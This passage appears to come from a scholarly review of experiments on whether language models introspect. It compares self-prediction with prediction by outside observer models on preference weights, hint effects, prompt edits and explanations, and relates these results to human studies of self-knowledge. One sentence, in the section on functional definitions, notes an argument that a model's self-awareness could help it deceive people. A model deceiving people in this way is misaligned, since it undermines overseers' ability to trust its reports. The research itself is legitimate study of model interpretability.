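|---|---|---|
| The original model | .10 | −.01 |
| The model finetuned on choices | .54 | .50 |
| The same model after training in reporting | .74 | .75 |

Because the weights are random, a model cannot succeed by using common sense. Most people like high ceilings, but Macbeth was as likely to have a weight of −60 on ceiling height as +60. A model that reports what buyers usually want should therefore score about zero, and the original models came close to that. GPT-4o scored slightly above zero, at .10, perhaps because the finetuning had not completely replaced its ordinary preferences.

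Using separate sessions rules out the kind of inference Bem described. A model that has just picked five low-ceilinged condos could infer from those choices that it dislikes high ceilings. These models could not see any of their choices when they gave their reports.

### What the finetuning may have stored

The finetuning may have separately taught a model to choose low ceilings when it plays Macbeth and to describe Macbeth as someone who dislikes high ceilings. The model could then repeat the description without using whatever produces its choices. Plunkett and colleagues accept that this could explain their results and say they are agnostic about whether the models introspected.

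The original models were weak observers because they knew nothing about the choices, like the 1977 observers who had only a summary of the applicant's file. An observer who knew the intended weights could report them and score .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini, which is higher than either model scored even after training. An outsider could estimate those weights from the 5,000 training examples, so the subjects' accuracy doesn't require any information beyond those examples.

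GPT-4o-mini can also serve as an outside observer in this experiment, because it was trained on exactly the same choices as GPT-4o. Its reports might predict GPT-4o's weights about as well as GPT-4o's own reports do. If they did, GPT-4o would have no self-advantage, and both models' reports would reflect their shared training.

A more demanding test would look at where each model failed to learn the intended weights. Suppose Macbeth's intended weight on ceiling height is −60, but one model's choices imply −20. If the model only repeats a description of Macbeth, it should report a weight near −60. If it draws on its own way of choosing, its report should be nearer −20. A report near −20 would still need to be compared with the original model's answer. The finetuned model may have drifted towards −20 because people generally like high ceilings, and a model could guess this without drawing on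 its own way of choosing.

Plunkett and colleagues found that training models to report their preferences also improved their reports of preferences that the finetuning had not supplied. They asked the models to choose on behalf of 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean buying cereal. The correlation between reported and estimated weights rose from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is evidence that the models learned more than the answers they were shown. But these weights weren't random, so common sense could again help the models guess them, and there was no outside observer to measure how much it helped. The training may only have taught the models to use the scale properly, for instance by giving a negative weight to attributes that count against an option.

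### Whether a hint changed the answer

Another way to ask a model about causes is to add something to its prompt and ask what would happen without it. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) added a hint after each of a set of academic multiple-choice questions, naming one of the four answers at random. The predictor saw the question and the hint, and had to say whether removing the hint would change the subject's answer and what the answer would then be. The subjects were Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B.

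Before training, Qwen got both parts right only 8.9% of the time. Removing the hint changed its answer in about two-thirds of cases, but it predicted a change in only 8.6%. Latané and Darley's subjects had similarly denied that bystanders influenced them. The researchers testing Qwen then trained each model to predict its own answers and, separately, the other model's.

| Both parts correct | Predicting Qwen | Predicting Llama |
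|---|---|---|
| Qwen, after training | 83.4% | 56.7% |
| Llama, after training | 58.1% | 63.8% |

Qwen's self-advantage is 25.3 points and Llama's is 7.1. Averaging the two removes the difference in general skill, as it did for Llama and GPT-4o, and leaves an advantage of about 16 points for a model predicting itself.

Li and colleagues found self-advantages on two other tasks, in which the models explained their internal activations. In one, they copied activations from a model's processing of one sentence, such as "Rome is the capital of", into its processing of another, such as "Paris is the capital of". A model had to predict how the answer would change. Qwen predicted its own answers correctly 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama predicting Qwen's. But Qwen scored 59.9% even when they trained it without showing it the copied activations, so it could work out most of the answers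 from the text and the other details of the copying.

In the other task, the predictor received a pattern of activation and described the kind of text that produces it, such as the names of cities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, notes that such explainers usually work better when they are built from the model they explain. Li and colleagues also tested models closely related to the subject. When the subject was Llama 3.1 8B, its own descriptions scored 76.2 out of 100 and Qwen's scored 70.3, but those from the earlier Llama 3 8B scored 77.0. When the subject was Google's Gemma 2 9B, its own descriptions scored 43.5, while those from a version with extra training in following instructions scored 57.1.

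These relatives probably did well because their activations resembled the subject's, since Li and colleagues found that explainers generally did better the more similar their activations were. The advantage over Qwen is therefore poor evidence that a model has information about itself that a close relative lacks. The hint experiment didn't use close relatives as observers, so similarity could also explain some of its 16 points.

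### Edits to real conversations

*Would this change your answer?* covers a much wider range of causes. The researchers ran models on prompts from real users and had another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, look for surprising behaviour. An automated investigator then made various edits to the prompt and measured how often the behaviour occurred after each one.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B was explaining code in which a function, randomNum, took two values labelled max and min. Given 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator changed the labels to a and b, the error occurred in only one of 30 responses, so the original labels had evidently misled the model.

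The researchers turned each experiment into a claim that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurred. They counted the claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if by at most 15, and they left out the cases in between. The false claims were also plausible, because the investigator had thought them worth testing. The predictor read the original conversation, including the subject's response, and answered yes or no.

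To test for privileged access, the researchers used the same two models as Li and colleagues, although they specify the instruction-following version of Llama. They trained both Qwen and Llama on 23,944 claims about Qwen, and separately trained both on the same number about Llama. They then tested the models on about 1,500 new claims about Qwen and 1,400 about Llama. Neither model did better on claims about itself than the other model trained on the same claims.

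All four trained models also matched or nearly matched Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on claims about the subject and saw only the conversation and the proposed edit. In a related test on Gemma 3 27B, Opus ranked a true claim above a false one about 81% of the time. The conversation therefore contains a good deal of evidence that a capable outsider can use to predict which edits will matter.

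Giving Opus tools that translate a model's activations into words or labels did not improve its predictions about Gemma. The tools' output often included the edited feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever that one caused the other. Gemma might still be able to use information that the tools missed, but the result is no evidence that the activations contain an easily readable account of the cause.

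The researchers' method of producing claims may favour observers. An outside model proposed every edit, so the test contains only causes that an outsider could think of. If a model sometimes knows about a cause that nobody else would suspect, the test would rarely reveal that knowledge. An experimenter could have the subject propose some of the edits, then see whether its proposals succeed more often than an observer's.

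### Why the two results differ

The same pair of models showed a clear self-advantage with hints and none with edited conversations, so the choice of models is unlikely to explain the conflict. *Would this change your answer?* offers two possible reasons. The advantage may be fragile, since Binder and colleagues had found none when they asked models about the effect of hints. Or a broad task may need more training data, because both models would have to learn what sorts of edits usually matter to the subject before the subject could benefit from any private information.

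More training data might therefore reveal a self-advantage. But in Li and colleagues' task of describing patterns of activation, the subject's lead over an outside model was largest when both had seen few examples. That result may not apply here, because the tasks are different. Training the self- and cross-trained models on increasing numbers of claims would show whether a gap opens between them.

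A more specific explanation is that the hint task largely tested whether a predictor could name the answer the subject would give without the hint, since getting both parts right required this. Qwen could do it by answering the question itself, while Llama had to learn which answers Qwen would give, including its mistakes.

Knowing the unaided answer also helps a predictor judge whether the hint mattered. The researchers chose each hint at random from four options, so about a quarter of the hints should have named the answer the subject would have given anyway, and removing those hints should not change the answer. Qwen's answer stayed the same on 466 of its 1,395 test questions, and such hints account for about 349 of those cases. On the other roughly 1,046 test questions, removing the hint changed Qwen's answer 929 times (89%).

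Qwen could therefore have done well by working out its own answer and predicting a change unless the hint named that answer. If it always knew its unaided answer, this rule would be right about 92% of the time. Qwen named its unaided answer correctly in 90.6% of cases. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, it should have got both parts right about 0.92 × 0.906 = 83% of the time, which is almost exactly its score. Qwen could have reached this score without knowing how strongly a hint affected it on a particular question, though this doesn't prove that it used the rule.

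Llama's results are a better test of that knowledge. The researchers gave it a weaker hint, describing the letter as the answer to a previous, unrelated question. By the same estimate, removing the hint changed Llama's answer in only about half of the cases where the hint named a different one, so the rule would often fail. When both models predicted whether Llama's answer would change, Llama scored 74.2 and Qwen scored 71.3 on a measure that weights changed and unchanged cases equally. This 2.9-point difference could be due to chance. The corresponding difference for Qwen was 16.5 points.

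The conflict may therefore be smaller than it looks. Li and colleagues' strongest result fits Binder and colleagues' finding that a finetuned model can predict its own short answers better than an outsider can. In the conversation test, both predictors could read the subject's response to the original prompt, so being able to predict that response was no longer an advantage. The claims were also about how often a behaviour occurred, and Blandfort and Pawar's models had almost no self-advantage on such rates.

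An experimenter could check this by showing both predictors the subject's answers with and without the hint on some training questions, then testing them only on questions where the hint names a different answer from the one the subject gave without it. On the test questions, she should also tell them the subject's answer without the hint and ask only whether the hint changed it. Any remaining self-advantage would be better evidence that the subject knows how the hint affected it. She could also give the original hint questions to the cross-trained models from the conversation study, to see whether the advantage returns.

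Without training, Qwen's reports also seem to depend more on how the question is asked than on the hint's effect. In the hint experiment, the untrained model almost always denied that removing the hint would change its answer. In *Would this change your answer?*, researchers asked the same model a yes-or-no question about other hints, and it almost always said its answer would change, whether or not this was true.

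Even when a model's reports follow a change in its behaviour, they may draw on its current answers. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), Qwen's behaviour changed as it learned to explain the effect of hints. At each step of training, the researchers made a chosen share of the example explanations match its current behaviour. When at least 70% matched, Qwen's explanations fitted its current behaviour better than its original behaviour, but at 60% or below they fitted neither well. Like Binder and colleagues' experiment on changed behaviour, this is evidence against the model relying on a fixed self-description, but it doesn't measure a self-advantage. A model would also keep up with its own changes if it answered the question afresh and applied a simple rule about hints.

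### Swapping one model's explanation for another's

The tests above require a prediction or a set of weights, but people usually want an explanation in words. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) judged such explanations by whether they helped another model predict the subject's answers. For example, the subject reads a description of an employee, predicts that she will leave her job, and explains why. The other model then reads about an employee who differs in one or two respects and predicts the subject's answer about her.

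The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, mostly medical, financial or about employment, with some moral dilemmas. Five other models served as predictors. Each made its prediction once with only the subject's original answer and once with the explanation as well. The measure, called normalized simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provided:

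gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.5% of the time without the explanation and 82.05% with it. The improvement was 9.55 points out of a possible 27.5, a gain of about 35%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%.

An explanation can be useful even if it contains no self-knowledge. Without an explanation, the predictors expected the subject's answer to change too often. When the answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a different one 17% to 39% of the time, compared with 12% to 20% when they had the explanation. Any sensible argument for the original answer might have made them more cautious about predicting a change.

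Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each subject's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. They used the three strongest models in each family and excluded predictors related to the model that wrote the explanation.

| Family of the subject | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from other models' explanations | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
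| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The subjects' own explanations helped more than other models' explanations in every family, and none of the 95% intervals for the difference included zero. But other models' explanations still provided about 90% of the benefit. Since the predictors were already right about 72% of the time, the differences in accuracy were between half a percentage point and just over one point, or about one extra correct prediction in 80 for the GPT-5 models.

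Some of the difference could come from reasoning that the subject wrote before answering. A model that can reread this reasoning has an advantage over one that can't, even without access to its own activations. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Gemma models didn't write such reasoning and still had a small advantage. With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanations kept an advantage of 3.4 points over GPT-5.2's, compared with 4.9 to 6.5 points with reasoning on. GPT-5.2's advantage over Claude was 8.9 points with reasoning off, though that figure is imprecise, and 4.7 to 6.6 points with it on.

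Similarity is harder to rule out. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised how recently she had joined, while Claude's also mentioned her low salary, junior position, age and education. When the researchers described a second employee with more education and longer service, the two models gave different answers. All five predictors got GPT-5.2's answer about this second employee right when they read its own explanation and wrong when they read Claude's.

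GPT-5.2 may have had access to the fact that length of service decided its answer. Or it may tend to mention length of service whenever it discusses employees, and also give it a lot of weight whenever it judges them. In that case, its explanation would reveal its general habits, even if it had no access to how it reached this particular answer. A closely related model with the same habits might write an equally useful explanation, but the researchers compared GPT-5.2's explanations only with those from other model families.

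The outside models, like Nisbett and Bellows's observers, also answered for themselves rather than trying to explain the subject. Their explanations could therefore be less useful simply because their reasons differed from the subject's. A stronger observer would read many of the subject's decisions, without explanations, and then explain a new one on the subject's behalf. If the subject's own explanation still helped predictors more, the advantage would be less likely to come from the subject's general habits.

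## What a tie or an advantage shows about direct access

Nisbett and Wilson inferred from ties between subjects and observers that people do not introspect on the causes of their responses. Binder and colleagues inferred from an advantage for subjects over observers that language models introspect on how they would behave. Both inferences depend on assumptions about how direct access would affect a subject's accuracy.

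### The argument from a tie

Nisbett and Wilson's reasoning can be set out in three steps:

1. If a subject knew a fact about herself directly, and reported what she knew, she would be more accurate about it than observers who have to infer it.
2. She is no more accurate than they are.
3. So she doesn't know it directly, or she didn't use that knowledge in her report.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Small samples often make it uncertain whether subjects and observers tie. Even when they tie exactly, the claim about what direct access would do can be false.

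If the observers are almost always right, direct access can add little accuracy, as with the judgments of intelligence in the job-applicant experiment. But the subjects also did no better than the observers on the judgments of liking, where anyone who knew the real causes could have been far more accurate.

The argument also assumes that direct knowledge is accurate. An inaccurate thermometer in a patient's mouth measures her temperature directly, but a nurse across the room may make a closer guess from her flushed face. Similarly, a woman might have a faint direct impression of what made her like an applicant, yet identify the cause less accurately than a stranger who reasons well about what people like.

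The observers may be introspecting too. When an experimenter asks an observer how an applicant's good looks would affect him, he may imagine meeting her, notice that he warms to her, and report that. If his mind works like the subject's, his answer will also be right about the subject. Nisbett and Wilson used observers to measure how accurate people can be using causal theories, but this observer has consulted his own reactions. He and the subject would then tie because both introspected, the subject on a real reaction and the observer on an imagined one.

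An experimenter could look for this by choosing subjects whose reactions the observers don't share. If a man who loves heights imagines standing on a high bridge, his own reaction will mislead him about how a woman who fears heights would feel there. If he predicts her fear correctly, he has probably reasoned from what he knows about her.

Shared mistakes are harder to explain as shared introspection. If both groups in the *Rabbit, Run* study had accurately observed how the passage about the crib affected them, neither should have said that it added to the scene's impact. But a reader might still have felt a pang at the description of the crib, known about the pang directly, and wrongly inferred that it raised her rating of the whole scene.

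A subject can also have access that she doesn't use. She may give a stock reason because it is easier, or because the question seems to call for one. This explanation is less plausible if the tie persists after training. In *Would this change your answer?*, models still had no self-advantage after training on about 24,000 claims about their own behaviour. That gave them plenty of opportunity to learn to use any useful private information they had about the causes of that behaviour, though more training might still have helped.

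### Access that need not be assumed

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson concluded that any introspective access people may have is "not sufficient to produce generally correct or reliable reports", which leaves room for some access. They also suggested that when people explain a response, they may not consult a memory of the mental process that produced it. Their strongest claim was that even correct reports do not come from direct awareness.

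The ties better support the more modest conclusion that a subject's accuracy is no reason to assume she has direct access if people without it are as accurate as she is. Bem had made a similar appeal to simplicity, but Nisbett and Wilson could apply it to reports they had checked against the facts.

This conclusion holds despite most of the objections. If the observers' scores are near the maximum, the subject may have direct access, but she doesn't need it to get her score. If her access is poor or she doesn't use it, it doesn't explain why her report is accurate.

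A tie is harder to interpret when observers consult their own reactions. If an observer can predict the subject only by noticing how he reacts himself, his accuracy depends partly on introspection, and causal theories alone can't explain it. The subject may still have no direct access to what caused her original response, because she too could have imagined the situation afresh when the experimenter asked about it.

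To show that people lack direct access, an experimenter has to find something they would have reported if they had access. Nisbett and Wilson describe such an experiment by Bem and McConnell. People who write an essay against their own views, and believe they freely chose to write it, often move towards the position they defended. Bem and McConnell had measured the writers' attitudes a week earlier, and asked them to recall what those attitudes had been. The writers said their earlier attitudes were the same as their current ones, although their attitudes had changed substantially. Control subjects recalled their earlier attitudes accurately.

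The writers could report their new attitude but not that it had changed. They might have noticed the change and then forgotten it, but this is still better evidence of missing access than a tie is, because they got a specific fact wrong.

### The argument from an advantage

The opposite argument starts from a subject who does better than the observer:

1. The subject and the observer have the same public evidence.
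2. The subject is more accurate about herself.
3. So she uses her inner states directly.

A subject's advantage over an observer doesn't establish that she has direct access to her own mind. She may have made better use of the evidence they share, or she may resemble herself more than the observer resembles her. Even if she has information the observer lacks, it may be an ordinary private fact, such as who her enemies are.

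Memory is a common source of such facts, and it can contain different kinds of knowledge. Suppose a woman chooses between two flats and later says she chose because of the kitchen. She may remember spending a long time in one of the kitchens, which a camera could also have recorded. Or she may remember thinking that the kitchen was dark, which she knew at the time because she was aware of the thought. But she can remember that thought without knowing that it decided her choice, and she may have inferred that it did.

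A language model in a new session has no such memories, but its weights may store a description of itself, like the description of Macbeth's tastes that Plunkett and colleagues' models may have acquired.

Naphade and colleagues found that training a model only on its behaviour can change what it reports about that behaviour. They finetuned Qwen3-8B on 500 ordinary questions to use one of 50 random labels as the first or second word of its reply. The training included no questions about the model itself. Afterwards, the model was better at predicting these labels when asked what its first or second word would probably be. They concluded that the model had learned to answer a question about a prompt as it would answer the prompt itself. If so, a model can get better at predicting its own behaviour without learning to examine itself.

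A model may also have a separate mechanism for questions about itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* cites an earlier case study in which one mechanism seemed to determine whether a model recognised a name, and another retrieved facts about the person. Such a model could correctly report that it knows about someone without checking whether it can retrieve any facts about them. People may do something similar when they infer from a few remembered fragments that they will recognise an answer.

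### "Near the summits of Mount"

Binder and colleagues suspect that their models predicted themselves by self-simulation. In their example, the experimenter asks a model what the second character of its response would be if someone asked it to complete the sentence "Near the summits of Mount".

A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers. One layer might compute "Fuji", the word the model would have given, and a later layer might pick out its second character. The model would then answer "u" without having written "Fuji".

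Another model might complete the sentence with "Everest". If it predicts the first model's answer by simulating itself, it will answer "v", the second letter of "Everest", and be wrong. So self-simulation produces a self-advantage wherever the two models would respond differently.

Several of Binder and colleagues' results fit this mechanism, though they did not test it directly. The models were worst at predicting long responses and later words, which would take more steps to simulate. The models were also fairly well calibrated, which the researchers take to suggest that a model may simulate a range of possible responses with their probabilities.

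The answer "u" resembles self-knowledge in that it is true, concerns the model, and would have been different if the model had preferred Everest. A woman who wonders how she would respond to a rude waiter may imagine the scene and notice what she wants to say. Most people would agree that she has learned something about herself.

But the model may not have treated the question as one about itself. It might have given the same answer if someone had asked for the second letter of a famous mountain. It may also have produced an answer and then picked out a character, as it does when it gives the second digit of 9 × 4, which Binder and colleagues don't count as introspection. If every other model came to prefer Fuji, the self-advantage would disappear, although the first model would still reach "u" in the same way.

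The philosopher Alex Byrne defends an account of human self-knowledge that makes the contrast less sharp. On his account, a woman who wants to know whether she believes it will rain thinks about the weather, not her own mind. Singh and colleagues call such methods "transparent" procedures. If people often learn what they believe by answering a question about the world, rerunning a task may be a normal way to gain self-knowledge.

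It also matters what information the model takes from the simulation. Anyone who has the word "Fuji" can find its second letter. But if the model would answer "Fuji" 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in that answer, it is reporting a fact about itself that the word alone doesn't reveal. Binder and colleagues suggest that models might estimate their confidence in factual answers in roughly this way, by generating possible answers internally and stating their probabilities.

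A simulation can also go wrong without giving the model any sign of the error. The question about the second character puts other words around the original sentence, and these might lead the simulation to produce "Everest" instead of "Fuji". If the model still answered "u" because it had information that it outputs "Fuji" when given the sentence alone, that information would have come from outside the simulation, possibly from a stored self-description.

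Naphade and colleagues tried to prevent self-simulation by forbidding written reasoning, but this can't stop a model from simulating its response internally. Their analysis suggests that something like this may have happened when models predicted how they would resolve ethical dilemmas. They studied attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier words, in Qwen3-32B. At one late layer, attention was spread more widely when the model predicted its eventual choice than when it chose immediately. In one example, copying this attention pattern into the immediate choice reproduced 23.9% of the difference between the two results. The researchers conjecture that wider attention leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma. If they are right, the model predicts its eventual choice partly by working through the dilemma more carefully.

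"u" is self-knowledge in the modest sense that the model can correctly report what it would say, but it is poor evidence that the model can observe how it produces its answers.

### Definitions that require more than an advantage

In their paper on temperature, Song and colleagues propose a definition based on cost. A process counts as introspection in an AI only if it yields information about the system's internal states more reliably than anything an outsider without special knowledge could do with the same amount of computation or less. If R is the reliability of a process and C is its computational cost, the condition is

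R(self-report) > R(p) for every outside process p with C(p) ≤ C(self-report)

The test considers how much computation each side uses, so slower hardware doesn't count against either. The self-report doesn't have to be perfectly reliable. The patient who reads a thermometer fails the test because anyone else could read it just as easily.

The answer "u" also seems to fail. An outsider can give the model the unfinished sentence and look at the second letter of its reply. At a temperature of 0, this method is always right. It also takes less computation than asking about a hypothetical response, since that question contains the same sentence and more. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks have no practical use because one could just run the model. Song and colleagues nevertheless cite that study as evidence of privileged self-access in larger models, so they may not mean to let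 the outsider try the prompt in question, though they do let the outsider prompt the model to find out its temperature.

The compute comparison changes when the response is long. An outsider can find out what a model will decide after ten pages of reasoning only by having it generate the ten pages. A one-word forecast from the model takes much less compute. If the forecast is accurate, and no other method that uses so little compute does as well, it could count as introspection. GPT-5.2's forecasts of its choices on ethical dilemmas are therefore better candidates for introspection than "u", though they still need to be compared with another model's forecasts.

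A report fails the definition if even one outside method that takes little computation does as well. For example, simple classifiers matched language models using only the prompt. Experiments can't show that a report meets the definition, because however many observers it outperforms, an untried method might still match it.

A stored self-description might also satisfy the definition. An outsider with only enough computation to see one or two of Macbeth's choices can't work out the five weights behind them, while the model might recite them. Song and colleagues ask how reliable a report is and how much computation it takes, and leave open how the model produces it. They would, however, accept an amendment excluding a model with a shortcut to one neuron's value, since such a state seems too low-level for introspection.

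Singh and colleagues require the model's report to rest on a second-order representation, meaning a representation of another representation or process, such as "my answer was a guess". Depending on internal activations isn't enough, because everything a language model does depends on them. For example, a model uses its activations to judge that a film review is positive, but nobody thinks it is introspecting on how it represents the review.

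They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule might be right nearly every time without representing the activations as activations. They think self-simulation fails for a similar reason. A model that extracts "u" from "Fuji" must represent the word, but not necessarily as its own answer.

Accurate reports can't show that a model has second-order representations of its own states, since processes without them can produce the same reports. Singh and colleagues suggest testing whether the supposed representation responds to other cases it ought to cover, and whether the model uses it, for instance to hedge when its processing has gone wrong. Experimenters should also separate the state being reported from its usual sign. For example, if tampering normally makes activations large, experimenters could enlarge them in some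 other way and see whether the model still reports tampering.

The demand fits accounts of self-knowledge in which people perceive their own mental states, or have thoughts about them, better than it fits Byrne's account. Singh and colleagues say they are targeting the claim that models have a dedicated ability to inspect their own activations. They also acknowledge that philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another.

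Lindsey would call the Mount Fuji case self-modelling, because "If I saw this sentence, I would say Fuji" describes how the model behaves, and he wants to reserve "introspection" for a model's access to its current states. He attributes models' advantage in predicting themselves to privileged access to the concepts they have learned.

He counts a report as introspection only if it is accurate and would have been different had the state been different. The state must also affect the report internally, not through the model reading its own earlier output. Finally, the model must have registered that it is in the state, not just put the state into words. Suppose someone stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. It may begin with the standard phrase "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" because of the stimulation. The sentence is true and the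 state caused it, but the model need not have recognised anything before saying the word.

Lindsey accepts that his experiments give only indirect evidence of such recognition. Researchers also disagree about what would count as recognition. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adopts his criteria and allows that detecting an anomaly can be the first stage. Singh and colleagues hold that a model could detect anomalies without any second-order representation.

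### When a functional definition is enough

Naphade and colleagues define introspection less strictly, as having accurate beliefs about one's own policy that are relevant to decisions. A model's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each possible next word after any text. The model is f-introspective if it can directly and accurately compute f, some property of what the policy produces. One such property is the second character of its reply. If the reply would be "Fuji", answering "u" could count as introspection, as long as the model didn't write out "Fuji" first. Lindsey also claims only functional awareness for his models. He argues that even this could make their explanations more useful, or help them to deceive people.

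Someone who wants to know whether a model will give dangerous advice has little reason to care whether its warning rests on a second-order representation. Singh and colleagues don't really dispute this. They note that the researchers they criticise define their targets functionally. They object mainly to the stronger reading that a phrase like "introspective awareness" suggests.

The mechanism behind a self-report still matters to someone who has to rely on reports she can't check. If a model recites a stored description of itself, the description may become outdated when developers retrain the model. If it predicts its responses by simulating them, its predictions will probably fail when the responses are too long to work out internally. The two kinds of report may be equally accurate on the cases she has tested, so she needs to know which kind she has before she trusts it on others.

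She also has a practical reason to include an observer. If another model can predict the dangerous advice as accurately and as cheaply, she gains nothing by asking the model itself.

### Three senses of "direct"

People who call self-knowledge direct may mean any of three things:

- **The subject has information that others lack.** The party-goer who knows that none of his enemies came has such information, even if he then consciously reasons out why he enjoyed himself.
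- **The state causes the report.** The patient's fever causes the thermometer reading and so causes him to say that he has a fever, although anyone could read the thermometer and he knows that he is relying on it.
- **The subject makes no conscious inference.** A woman may simply find herself sure that she enjoyed a party because of the company. She may have no private information about the cause, and the company may have had nothing to do with her enjoyment.

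Comșa and Shanahan explain that traditional accounts of introspection require privileged access and immediacy. Their own definition drops both requirements but keeps the causal link between a state and the report of it. Song and colleagues restored the requirement of privileged access. Because observers can have very different evidence, anyone claiming privileged access has to say which observers the subject is better informed than.

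Aoki and colleagues say that a model has strict privileged access to something if its internal states encode it and someone reading its inputs and outputs can't reliably recover it. They compare this with hunger, which other people have to judge from someone's face, words or physiology. A researcher who can record activations has evidence that a reader lacks, so a model that outperforms readers may not outperform the researcher. Observer tests therefore measure whether a subject uses information that the observers in the test lack. An advantage for the subject is evidence that it does, once the experimenter has accounted for similarity and for observers who make poor use of what they see. If the subject and observers tie, that is evidence that any such information didn't make the subject more accurate.

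Neither an advantage nor a tie shows whether the state a subject describes causes her report. An advantage suggests that something about the subject affects her report without passing through the public evidence, but this influence may not come from the state she describes. For example, a model could report its choices accurately from a stored description of Macbeth's tastes, even if the process of choosing played no part in the report. A tie doesn't rule out a causal link, because the state may cause the report and also leave signs that observers can see.

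A state may also affect what people do without affecting what they say. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Valins and Ray on people who were afraid of snakes. The subjects heard what they took to be their own heartbeats, which sped up before electric shocks but not at pictures of snakes. Afterwards, they approached a live boa constrictor more closely than people who thought the same sounds were meaningless, but they didn't report being less afraid. If they really were less afraid, an observer who watched them approach the snake might have described their fear more accurately than they did.

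Researchers can study whether a model's report causally depends on the internal signal it describes without using an observer. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) uses a task that lets them check this. The researchers say that their results neither support nor contradict privileged access, and that testing for it would require training another model to predict the first one's responses.

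Experiments that alter a model's activations, such as Lindsey's, provide evidence about causation that observer comparisons can't, because the experimenter changes the state and sees whether the report changes too. They don't settle how much the model registers about the state. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that models could often detect an injected concept without being able to name it, and Singh and colleagues found that models also reported injections when only the prompt was unusual.

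Observer tests reveal least about whether the subject made a conscious inference. In the philosopher David Rosenthal's theory, a mental state is conscious if the person has a suitable thought that she is in it and didn't reach that thought by an inference she is aware of making. On this view, a man who concludes that he is angry only because his therapist has persuaded him may be right, but his anger isn't yet conscious.

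Rosenthal's condition allows unconscious inference. Nisbett and Wilson's subjects could therefore meet it even if they inferred every explanation they gave, as long as they didn't notice themselves inferring. A subject with a large self-advantage could fail it by deliberately working out her answer from memory. Banning written reasoning doesn't settle whether a language model meets the condition, because written reasoning and conscious inference are different things. Lederman and Mahowald mention Rosenthal's theory because it might bear on the welfare of AI systems, but they take no position on whether their models' reports are of the kind it requires. An experimenter can ask people how they reached their answers, but their replies would be further reports about their own mental processes and would need checking just as much.
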